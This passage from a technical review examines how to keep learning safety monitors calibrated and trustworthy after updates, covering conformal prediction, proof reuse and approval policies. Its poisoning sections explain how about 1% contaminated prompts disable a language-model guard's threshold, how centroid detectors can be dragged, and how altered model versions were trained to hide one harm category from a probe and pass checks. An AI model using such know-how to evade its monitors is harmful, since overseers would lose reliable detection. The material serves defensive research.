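A rule that moves the threshold directly, like that of Jadhav and colleagues, also needs the new scores to stay in the old range. If a refitted score ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, then with a step of 0.05 the bound on excess false alarms would rise from 21 to 201.

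Scoring each case before learning from it matters because the bound covers only the errors that the rule counts. A monitor that learned first would usually count too few errors. Even in the right order, the recorded scores can't support a bound on a single case, because they come from many versions of the monitor. For a single-case bound, the operator still needs a buffer of cases that the monitor never trains on.

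Continual training can work well with recalibration. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) tested this on simulated drifting streams of 10,000 cases. Scores from a model that kept learning gave narrower intervals than scores from pretrained models, while coverage stayed stable around its target.

### Changing the score and the threshold together

*AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) adapts both the threshold and the score of a forecaster that draws a region around each predicted position. The threshold sets the region's size, and the score sets its shape. Shape matters when, for example, wind pushes a drone's errors in one direction, because adjusting the threshold alone can only enlarge the region in every direction.

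AdaptNC adjusts the threshold at every time step, using the parallel copies of ACI that Gibbs and Candès proposed. It also fits a new shape to past forecast errors every 20 or 100 time steps, depending on the task. If the copies with large step sizes are doing best, conditions are probably changing quickly, so AdaptNC gives recent errors more weight.

A new shape changes the scores, which can suddenly make the threshold wrong. Tumu and colleagues call this coverage shock. To reduce it, they restart the threshold rule after each change of shape and replay the latest observations as if the new score had already been in use.

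They ran 50 simulations of 6,000 steps for each of three tasks, with a coverage target of 90%. Each cell gives the coverage and the average size of the region:

| Task | AdaptNC | AdaptNC without replay | Adaptive threshold only | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a robot indoors by radio signals | 90.6%, 27.8 | 94.8%, 38.6 | 92.2%, 43.1 | 97.1%, 98.9 |
| Predicting eight agents in a shared space | 91.6%, 43.6 | 87.9%, 73.5 | 80.0%, 52.7 | 3.0%, 0.7 |
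| Tracking a drone with wearing actuators | 92.5%, 0.04 | 80.1%, 0.07 | 87.4%, 0.44 | 60.1%, 0.21 |

AdaptNC came closer to the target coverage than the adaptive threshold did on all three tasks, and its regions were smaller. Without replay, its coverage was too low on two tasks and its regions were larger on all three.

However, about a quarter of AdaptNC's regions were vacuous, meaning too large to rule anything out, compared with about a fifth for the adaptive threshold. A vacuous region always counts as correct, so if a quarter of the steps have one, overall coverage of 91% means about 88% on the others. Tumu and colleagues suggest that a robot could treat a vacuous region as a sign of major change and switch to a safe fallback controller.

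Replay also complicates the guarantee, because it moves the error level outside the usual rule. If D is the sum of all these extra movements, ACI's equation for the number of excess errors becomes, for each copy,

number of errors − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1} + D) / γ

With γ = 0.005, if replays raised the level by 0.01 every 100 steps, they would add two errors per 100 steps, and the long-run error rate would be 12% instead of 10%.

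Tumu and colleagues prove that a copy's error rate still converges to the target if the average size of these movements shrinks to zero and the level stays between 0 and 1. The movements shrink if successive scores become increasingly alike and few replayed cases lie close to the threshold. These requirements describe a system that settles after a change, so the theorem offers little assurance for a robot whose operating conditions keep changing.

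The paper also claims that AdaptNC keeps Gibbs and Candès's long-run guarantee for any sequence of scores. That argument covers changes to the score but not restarts of the error level. An operator who needs the exact ACI bound could rescore the stored cases after an update and leave the error level unchanged, though coverage might take longer to recover.

### The formal claims of Lin and colleagues

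Lin and colleagues state two results for their vehicle monitor. The monitor forecasts the robustness value, which is the smallest safety margin over the next five steps, and raises an alarm if the forecast is below the adaptive margin of error, C_t.

By Lemma 1, the probability that the true robustness value is no more than C_t below the forecast, averaged over time, approaches 90%. In the corridor study, a drive lasts at most 200 steps and the monitor starts after 15, so the guaranteed average probability for a full drive is only about 79%.

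Theorem 1 concerns safety. If the forecast exceeds C_t at every step, so that the monitor never raises an alarm, the average probability that the vehicle keeps its safety rule is at least 90% minus the same shortfall. The theorem does not apply to a drive on which the monitor raises even one alarm.

The counting argument for ACI also limits how many violations the monitor can miss, whether or not it raises alarms at other times. If the monitor stays silent before a violation, the forecast was above C_t but the true value was below zero, so the forecast error exceeded C_t. The number of missed violations is therefore at most 10% of all steps plus 21. This bound is still weak when violations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 steps precede a violation, the bound allows the monitor to miss all 50.

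All three statements require the rule to compare each forecast error with the threshold in force when the monitor made the forecast. The published Algorithm 2 uses a later threshold. The true robustness value is known only five steps after the forecast, so at step t the algorithm calculates the error of the forecast from step t − 5. It adds this error to its stored errors, computes C_t from the enlarged set, and checks whether the same error exceeds C_t. But the alarm decision at step t − 5 used C_{t−5}. The long-run bound therefore covers old forecasts compared with new thresholds, not with the thresholds used to decide the alarms.

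The difference can be large if forecast errors grow at every step, because each new error is then the largest so far. The algorithm lowers its error level until C_t usually equals the largest stored error, which is the new one, so it counts the new error as covered. On a 200-step drive, the algorithm would count about four in five forecasts as covered, even though every forecast missed by more than the margin in force when the monitor made it. Real errors rise and fall, so the difference should usually be smaller.

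The proof of Lemma 1 relies on a result from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) for one-step-ahead forecasts, whose outcomes arrive much sooner. To correct for this, the monitor could store C_t with each forecast and use that value when the outcome arrives. The delay would still loosen the bound slightly. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) handles a similar delay with staggered updates, which extend coverage from single steps to a multi-step horizon.

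Algorithm 2 also contains a smaller mistake. At step 20 it requires the 18th smallest stored error, but it has stored only ten. The rank should presumably depend on the number of stored errors instead of the number of steps.

Lin and colleagues checked both results in simulation, and coverage and safety stayed within the stated bounds. They ran this check without incremental learning, so it tested only the original forecaster. In theory, adding forecasters shouldn't matter, because ACI's bound holds for any source of scores, but the published check doesn't confirm this for the full monitor.

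### Allowing for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction bounds the error probability of each forecast, which is a stronger guarantee than a bound on the long-run average error. The bound holds as long as the distribution of scores has shifted by at most a stated amount, ε, since calibration. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to forecast violations of safety rules written in signal temporal logic (STL).

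In its simplest form, the method calibrates for a lower error rate than it guarantees. If a shift can change the probability of any event by at most eight percentage points, a threshold with a 2% error rate before the shift has at most a 10% error rate afterwards. A conformal threshold needs at least 49 calibration cases for a 2% error rate, but only nine for 10%. If the bound on the shift is as large as the target error rate, the method gives no finite threshold.

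Lin and colleagues compared their monitor with this method. Their calibration sets allowed an ε of at most 0.08 for the corridor and 0.03 for the race track. But the estimated shift, measured as total variation distance, was 0.14 and 0.16 even under the training conditions, and reached 0.25 and 0.45 under changed conditions. All four estimates exceed the 10% target, so no permissible ε would have supported the guarantee.

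This explains why the guarantee did not apply, but not why the method did so badly. An allowance for shift should only raise the threshold, so robust conformal prediction should cover at least as many cases as the ordinary version with the same calibration scores. But in the corridor under training conditions, it covered 41% and the ordinary version covered 92%. The size of the shift can't account for this, and Lin and colleagues give no other reason, so their comparison is poor evidence of how well the method works in practice.

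Learning can reduce or increase the measured shift. With five other vehicles on the track, the added forecasters reduced the distance from 0.45 to 0.22. With the noisiest sensor readings in the corridor, they increased it from 0.24 to 0.32, yet the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction rose from 72% to 87%. The distance measures any difference from the calibration scores, so it can increase even when forecasts improve.

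Estimating the shift after each update requires new cases, which the operator could often use to recalibrate directly. Bounding the shift in advance avoids the need for new cases. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses such a bound for a robot controller that changes between episodes. A threshold calibrated under one controller is valid only for that controller, so the method adds an offset for the difference between the old and new score distributions. It assumes that the effect of switching controllers has a known limit.

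The same idea works for a monitor. If an update can raise any safe case's score by at most 0.03, raising the threshold by 0.03 preserves the old bound on false alarms but loses some detections. If the new threshold also changes how the vehicle behaves, for example because the vehicle brakes at every alarm, the 0.03 limit must cover the effect of that change on the scores. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with such feedback in teams of robots, whose safety margins influence the scores they later produce.

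### Risks outside every statistical bound

None of these statistical guarantees ensures that a monitor will detect a new kind of failure. Bounds on false alarms apply only to safe cases, and bounds on misses only to unsafe cases like those in the calibration set. If a guard's calibration set contains no encoded attacks, its 5% miss rate is no evidence that it will catch any of them.

The guarantees also don't ensure safety at a given moment, since a long-run average can hide bursts of errors. A bound for the next case is also an average, taken over the cases that might come next. If a tenth of a vehicle's failures happen in fog, a monitor that misses all of those and no others has a miss rate of 10% overall but 100% in fog.

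A separate bound for fog requires failures recorded in fog to limit misses, and safe runs in fog to limit false alarms. Data from clear weather can replace them only if we assume how fog changes the scores. ACI can start without fog data, but its bound applies to all conditions in the stream together.

### Reusing a proof after an update

A formal proof can cover every input in a stated region, including rare ones. For example, it might show that a monitor's risk score is at least 0.7 whenever a robot arm is within ten centimetres of a person, with the alarm threshold at 0.5. But the proof applies only to the network for which it was derived and to inputs that fit its description of the region.

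*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that proving local robustness (that small changes to an input don't change the answer) is difficult for large networks, because the methods can handle only a limited number of neurons or of changed input values. Many desired properties also lack a formal specification. In the workflow Bensalem and colleagues describe, engineers attempt a proof only after less demanding searches have found no failures. They ultimately aim for statistical guarantees.

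Engineers keep improving learned components, and repeating the whole proof after every update would take a lot of work. Cheng and Yan's *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* gives sufficient conditions for an earlier proof to carry over when the weights are fine-tuned or the range of inputs is enlarged. It aims to limit the new analysis to a small part of the network. A change that fails these conditions may still be safe, but it needs a new proof.

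The calculation is simple for a monitor with a risk score θ·z that updates only its last-layer weights θ. If the feature vector z has length at most 5 everywhere in the region, moving the weights by a distance d changes the score by at most 5d. The proof in the example has a margin of 0.2 between the score and the threshold, so it remains valid as long as the weights stay within 0.04 of their values in the proof.

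The limit applies to the total distance from those values, so many small updates can use up the margin just as one large update can. Moving the threshold also uses up the margin. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the margin and reduces the permitted distance to 0.02.

An operator could reject every update that exceeds this limit, but the monitor might then be unable to learn a change that requires very different weights. A new version of the monitored system can also change the features themselves, including their length, so the operator has to prove the property again.

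## Manipulated data and the approval of updates

The guarantees for a learning monitor concern the data it records, which outsiders can often influence. An attacker facing a frozen monitor can only look for inputs it already misses. If the monitor learns, the attacker can also try to change what it misses, and any success also helps later attackers. A guard for a public chatbot is especially exposed because anyone can send it prompts. The data for a factory robot's monitor come from a few people on site, so honest mistakes are more likely than malice.

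False labels can undermine even adaptive conformal inference, whose long-run bound needs no assumptions about the inputs. Under the threshold rule Jadhav and colleagues use for robots, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045. If someone wrongly records ten correct alarms as false, the threshold can rise by 0.45, almost half its range. The bound still holds for the recorded false alarms, but the monitor may miss most failures.

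### A contaminated calibration buffer

Shire and Kim tested what happens to a guard's reset threshold when some of the 1,000 stored "benign" prompts are actually harmful ones with high scores. With ten such prompts, 1% of the buffer, the guard caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts in the nine test cases, compared with 35% to 72% with a clean buffer.

So few prompts can do this because the target was a 1% false-alarm rate, which set the threshold at the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores. If ten harmful prompts score above every benign one, the threshold becomes the lowest of those ten scores. No benign prompt in the buffer reaches it, and hardly any harmful prompts elsewhere do. If only five harmful prompts score above every benign one, the threshold is the fifth-highest benign score, which roughly halves the false-alarm rate. In four of the nine cases, this lowered the detection rate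 by at least ten percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker must contaminate the same share of a larger buffer. With 5,000 stored prompts, the threshold is the fiftieth-highest score, so disabling it takes 50 contaminated prompts, which is again 1%. This share equals the target false-alarm rate, so the guards with the lowest targets are the easiest to disable. Shire and Kim tested only buffers of 1,000 prompts.

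Besides keeping attackers away from the buffer, an operator can have a reviewer go down the ranking from the highest score and remove harmful prompts until ten prompts are confirmed as benign. Only the highest scores matter, so the reviewer does not need to read the other 980 or so. A sudden lack of false alarms is another warning sign. A guard that should flag about 100 of 10,000 benign prompts a day but flags none probably has the wrong threshold.

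Setting the threshold from unlabelled traffic instead of stored prompts barely helps. When 1% of the traffic was already harmful, the guard caught 15% to 49% of harmful prompts after another 1% was added, and less than 2% after 2% was added. This method tolerates slightly more contamination because the harmful prompts already in the traffic move the threshold's rank down from tenth to about fifteenth.

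Two other repairs resisted contamination better but didn't reliably restore the operating point. One re-estimates the average and spread of each activation from recent traffic. Its detection rate fell by ten points only when contamination reached 10% to 25%, but even on clean traffic its false-alarm rate was 5 to 24 times the target. The other, realignment, maps the new model's activations back to the old model's and keeps the old threshold. Contamination of up to 1% changed its false-alarm rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests. But even without contamination, one form of the map missed the target false-alarm rate by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the other in 13.

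### How far an attacker can move a detector

The theory of such attacks is older than guardrails for language models. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studied a simple detector for attacks on computer networks. The detector averages past inputs to find the centre of normal traffic, and raises an alarm when a new input lies more than a fixed radius from that centre. It learns from every input it accepts, so an attacker can gradually pull the centre towards an attack that the detector would otherwise flag.

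How much effort this takes depends on the detector's memory. If the detector averages over everything it has ever seen, each new input counts for less than the one before. If it keeps a window of fixed size, every new input has the same influence. The table gives the number of inputs needed to move the centre of a detector that starts with 1,000 inputs, assuming the worst case in which the attacker supplies all the new data:

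| Distance moved | Unlimited memory | Window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | at least 650 | 500 |
| 1 radius | at least 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | at least 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | at least 19,000 | 3,000 |

Unlimited memory makes it very hard for an attacker to shift the detector far, but it also prevents the detector from following genuine changes. The properties that let a monitor adapt therefore also make it easier to manipulate. Discounting old data works much like a window. With a discount of 0.999 per run, as in the refitted robot monitor, all past runs together never outweigh 1,000 new ones. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored input most similar to the new one, hoping to preserve variety, but the attack still advanced at a steady rate.

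The attack becomes much harder if genuine inputs keep arriving. Each one pulls the centre back towards its original position, and the pull grows with distance. If the attacker controls a share ν of the inputs, the two forces balance when the centre has moved by an average of

ν / (1 − ν)

radii. With 5% of the traffic, the limit is 0.053 radii, however long the attack continues. An attack that lies further outside the boundary than this will fail.

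This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every genuine input. In practice, once the centre has moved, some genuine inputs fall outside the radius. The detector then flags them and doesn't learn from them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attacker's share of the accepted data grows. A cap on false alarms stops this. If more than a share α of genuine inputs trigger an alarm, the detector stops learning and reloads a version known to be safe. The limit then becomes

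(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With 5% of the traffic and a cap of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than if the detector accepted every genuine input.

Kloft and Laskov applied the theory to recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. They simulated one attack calculated to need 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Even 5.5% may be impractical for an attacker on a busy website, but on a service with 10,000 inputs a day it is only 550 inputs a day.

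These shares are well above the 1% that disabled the reset threshold, mainly because an average depends on all the data, while a 1% threshold depends only on the highest scores. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different detectors and attacks.

The theory also assumes that normal traffic doesn't change. After an abrupt but genuine change, many harmless inputs fall outside the radius, so the cap would stop learning just when the detector needs to adapt. Someone then has to find out whether an attack or new operating conditions caused this. Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes time and requires inputs known to be genuine. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until the estimated rate is reliable enough to use in deciding whether the detector should learn from the data.

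Other researchers have demonstrated poisoning against conformal prediction and against the update loops of classifiers that detect jailbreaks, according to Shire and Kim.

### An update that hides one kind of harm

An attacker who controls the new version of the monitored model doesn't need access to the monitor's data. Shire and Kim trained 30 altered versions of a language model, each meant to lower the probe's scores for one of three categories of harmful prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the detection rate for that category fell by at least ten points, even after they reset the threshold. The altered model also had to look like an ordinary update otherwise and pass two of their checks for outdated probes, the estimated false-alarm rate and the AUROC rule.

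For one of the three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs at the stronger setting. The result is limited and comes from a single model, but it refuted the researchers' prediction that no single attack would evade both checks.

The false-alarm check could hardly have detected the problem, because it uses no harmful prompts. The AUROC check does use them, but it combines all categories. If a category makes up a tenth of the harmful prompts and its own AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the overall AUROC falls by only 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 drop needed to raise a flag.

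Checking each category separately worked better. Shire and Kim set aside 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, which neither the attack nor the evaluation used, and measured the largest fall in detection rate in any category. At the stronger setting, this check flagged all eight models in which the targeted category had lost at least ten points at both thresholds, including the three that the other checks had missed. Shire and Kim set the alarm level so that the check would raise no false alarms in the 603 tests on clean updates.

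The check was added after the results of the attack were known, and no attacker tried to evade it. It also gave only a rough estimate of how much detection had fallen, because with 50 prompts in a category, a drop of ten percentage points means only five more missed prompts. The check protects only the categories it covers, and only while attackers don't know which prompts it uses.

### Tests before an updated monitor takes over

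These results suggest testing an updated monitor while the old one is still in charge. The operator needs:

- **Labelled cases from every earlier condition.** The operator resets the candidate's thresholds with the calibration buffers, then measures its false-alarm and detection rates on further cases. The buffers can't serve for both, because a threshold set on 200 safe cases always gives the intended false-alarm rate on those same cases.
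- **Harmful cases of each category, kept out of training.** Results have to be separate for each category, since an average can hide a large loss in one of them. Harmless cases that resemble each category are also necessary, or a guard that blocks a whole language or subject will pass.
- **A trial beside the old monitor.** Both versions score the same live inputs, but only the old one can raise an alarm.
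- **A way back.** The operator keeps the old weights and thresholds, together with a record of which data went into each update.

The trial needs relatively few labels, because reviewers can compare the two monitors by labeling only the prompts that one flags and the other doesn't. Suppose the monitors disagree on 80 of 10,000 prompts, and reviewers find that 50 of the 80 are harmful. If the new monitor flagged 35 of those and the old one flagged 15, the new one caught 20 more harmful prompts, and reviewers didn't have to label the remaining 9,920. The trial doesn't show how many harmful prompts both monitors missed, so it can't replace the tests on known harmful cases.

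In a silent trial on a robot, the run also continues when only the candidate monitor would have raised an alarm, so the outcome shows whether that alarm would have been justified. If the old monitor stops the run, the outcome remains unknown.

Restoring the previous version of the monitor may not be enough after an attack, because slow contamination can affect several versions before anyone notices. A record of the data used in each update lets the operator find the last version from before the contamination began. Restoring that version discards whatever the monitor has since learned from genuine data, unless the operator can remove the contaminated cases and repeat the later updates.

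A monitor that changes after every run can't go through full approval testing each time. One solution is to let a copy learn continuously in the background and replace the live monitor with it only at intervals, after testing. The live monitor then adapts more slowly to changing conditions, but a bad batch of data can't affect it immediately.

### Erosion through repeated approval

Even careful tests can miss small losses. Suppose two versions disagree on 4% of failures and the new one catches one percentage point fewer. That loss would exceed two standard deviations only with about 1,600 recorded failures, far more than most robot operators will ever have. An approval rule therefore has to tolerate some apparent loss, or it would reject many good updates by chance. But if each version is allowed to be one point worse than the last, ten approved updates can lower the share of failures caught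 by ten percentage points.

Drug researchers call this effect bio-creep. It can happen when companies only have to show that each new drug isn't much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software because developers can change it quickly and often.

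They simulated several policies for approving new versions of a diagnostic classifier. A version is acceptable relative to an earlier one if it improves at least one of two measures, the detection rate and the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, and lowers neither by more than five points. The policies differ mainly in which earlier versions a new one must be compared with. All except blanket approval test new versions on data collected after the developer proposed them, so a developer can't tune a version to the test.

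Requiring one improvement doesn't prevent erosion. In one simulation, each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next proposal did the reverse. Each step looks like a fair trade, but every two steps cost 1.25 points on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals first improved and then alternately got worse and better. In a third, the developer simply retrained the model on more and more data. The table gives the detection rate of the last approved version in the first two simulations, and the average over the whole period in the third:

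| Policy | Slowly worsening | Rising and falling | Retrained on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed about nine updates in the first simulation, which together lowered both measures by about seven points. Comparing only with the first version prevented this decline but allowed later improvements to be lost. In the second simulation, this policy approved about 42 updates and ended five points below the policies that compared with more recent versions.

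Comparing each update with every approved version avoids both problems. If the tests make no errors, the current version can never be more than five points worse on either measure than the best approved version.

Tests make errors, and these also accumulate. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad version, 20 bad proposals lead to one bad approval on average. The policy that compares each proposal with every approved version therefore has an error budget, which requires the expected number of bad approvals to stay below 0.2 over any window of 15 time points. Each test uses part of this budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. With an unlimited window, the budget would eventually run out and almost no update could pass.

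Strict approval policies delay good updates. In the third simulation, where nearly all changes were improvements, approving every update gave an average detection rate almost ten percentage points higher than the strictest policy did. The gap closed over time, and all policies that allowed updates ended at about 95% or 96%. How strict a safety monitor's policy should be depends on whether harmful updates are more likely than delays to cause missed failures.

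These policies' main weakness for a monitor is that they assume stable conditions. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), the earlier methods control the error rate only if all data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues also simulated proposals that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The strictest policy approved some of them because they happened to look good during the test. Its average detection rate was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions stays fairly constant before relying on such a policy.

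Operators update monitors because conditions change, so this assumption will often fail. Separate tests for each known condition would help. A version that does better at night could then replace the old one only at night, or at all times if tests show that it is also acceptable by day. These tests don't solve the problem for conditions that have not occurred yet.

### Approving a plan for changes in advance

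Regulators face the same choice between reviewing every update and approving a procedure. Feng and colleagues were responding to a 2019 discussion paper by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Until then, the agency had approved medical devices only with "locked" algorithms, which could not change without a new review. Under its proposal, a manufacturer could submit two documents in advance, one describing the changes it expected to make and the other explaining how it would ensure that each change was safe and effective. Once the FDA had approved both, changes that followed the plan would need no further review.

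The paper didn't specify what the procedure had to contain, and Feng and colleagues tried to fill that gap. Their results show that a regulator who approves a plan that compares each version only with the last one is in effect allowing performance to decline slowly. The procedure also has to withstand developers whose interests differ from those of patients. Feng and colleagues note that drug and device makers have made changes without medical benefit to extend patents or to make comparison harder for competitors.

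A fully automatic procedure probably cannot work indefinitely, because permanent error control would block too many good updates. Experts could instead do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. For a monitor, this review would be a good time to compare the current version with the original under every known condition.

Industries that certify vehicles have been more cautious. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports the work of experts from aviation, rail and car companies. They considered only models that finish learning before the system enters service, as a reasonable first step towards certification.

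### Re-assessing only part of a safety case

In many safety-critical industries, a developer must present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues stress that someone has to maintain this case throughout the system's life, and that developers should decide before deployment how to respond when a monitor raises an alert.

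Retraining can invalidate the safety case, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. The usual response is to repeat the whole assessment, which is expensive enough to discourage useful updates. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes redoing only the affected parts. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which most layers of a network stay fixed while a few are retrained on new data.

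Their process has three stages:

1. Before deployment, developers build the safety case and go through its assumptions to decide what to monitor. If a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, for example, the system needs a way to notice when a child is speaking.
2. When a monitor reports that an assumption no longer holds, or a developer wants to improve the model, experts assess which parts of the safety case are affected. They may decide to restrict how the system is used instead of retraining it.
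3. If retraining is necessary, developers plan it so that as much of the existing evidence as possible remains valid. They then repeat the affected parts of the assessment and update the monitors.

The difficult step is deciding what an update has left unaffected. Picardi and colleagues rely on expert judgement for this and don't expect to automate it. Keeping most of a network fixed reduces the computation needed for retraining, but refitting even just the last layer of a monitor can change every risk score, and therefore the false-alarm rate in every condition. Evidence about the fixed layers, the original data or the sensors may still be valid. Measurements of detection and false alarms need repeating, as does any formal proof that depends on the changed weights.

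The proposal covers only retraining in separate rounds, not models that learn continuously while in use. A monitor that updates after every run would need a safety case for the learning rule itself, including limits on how much the rule can change the monitor and on who can supply training data.
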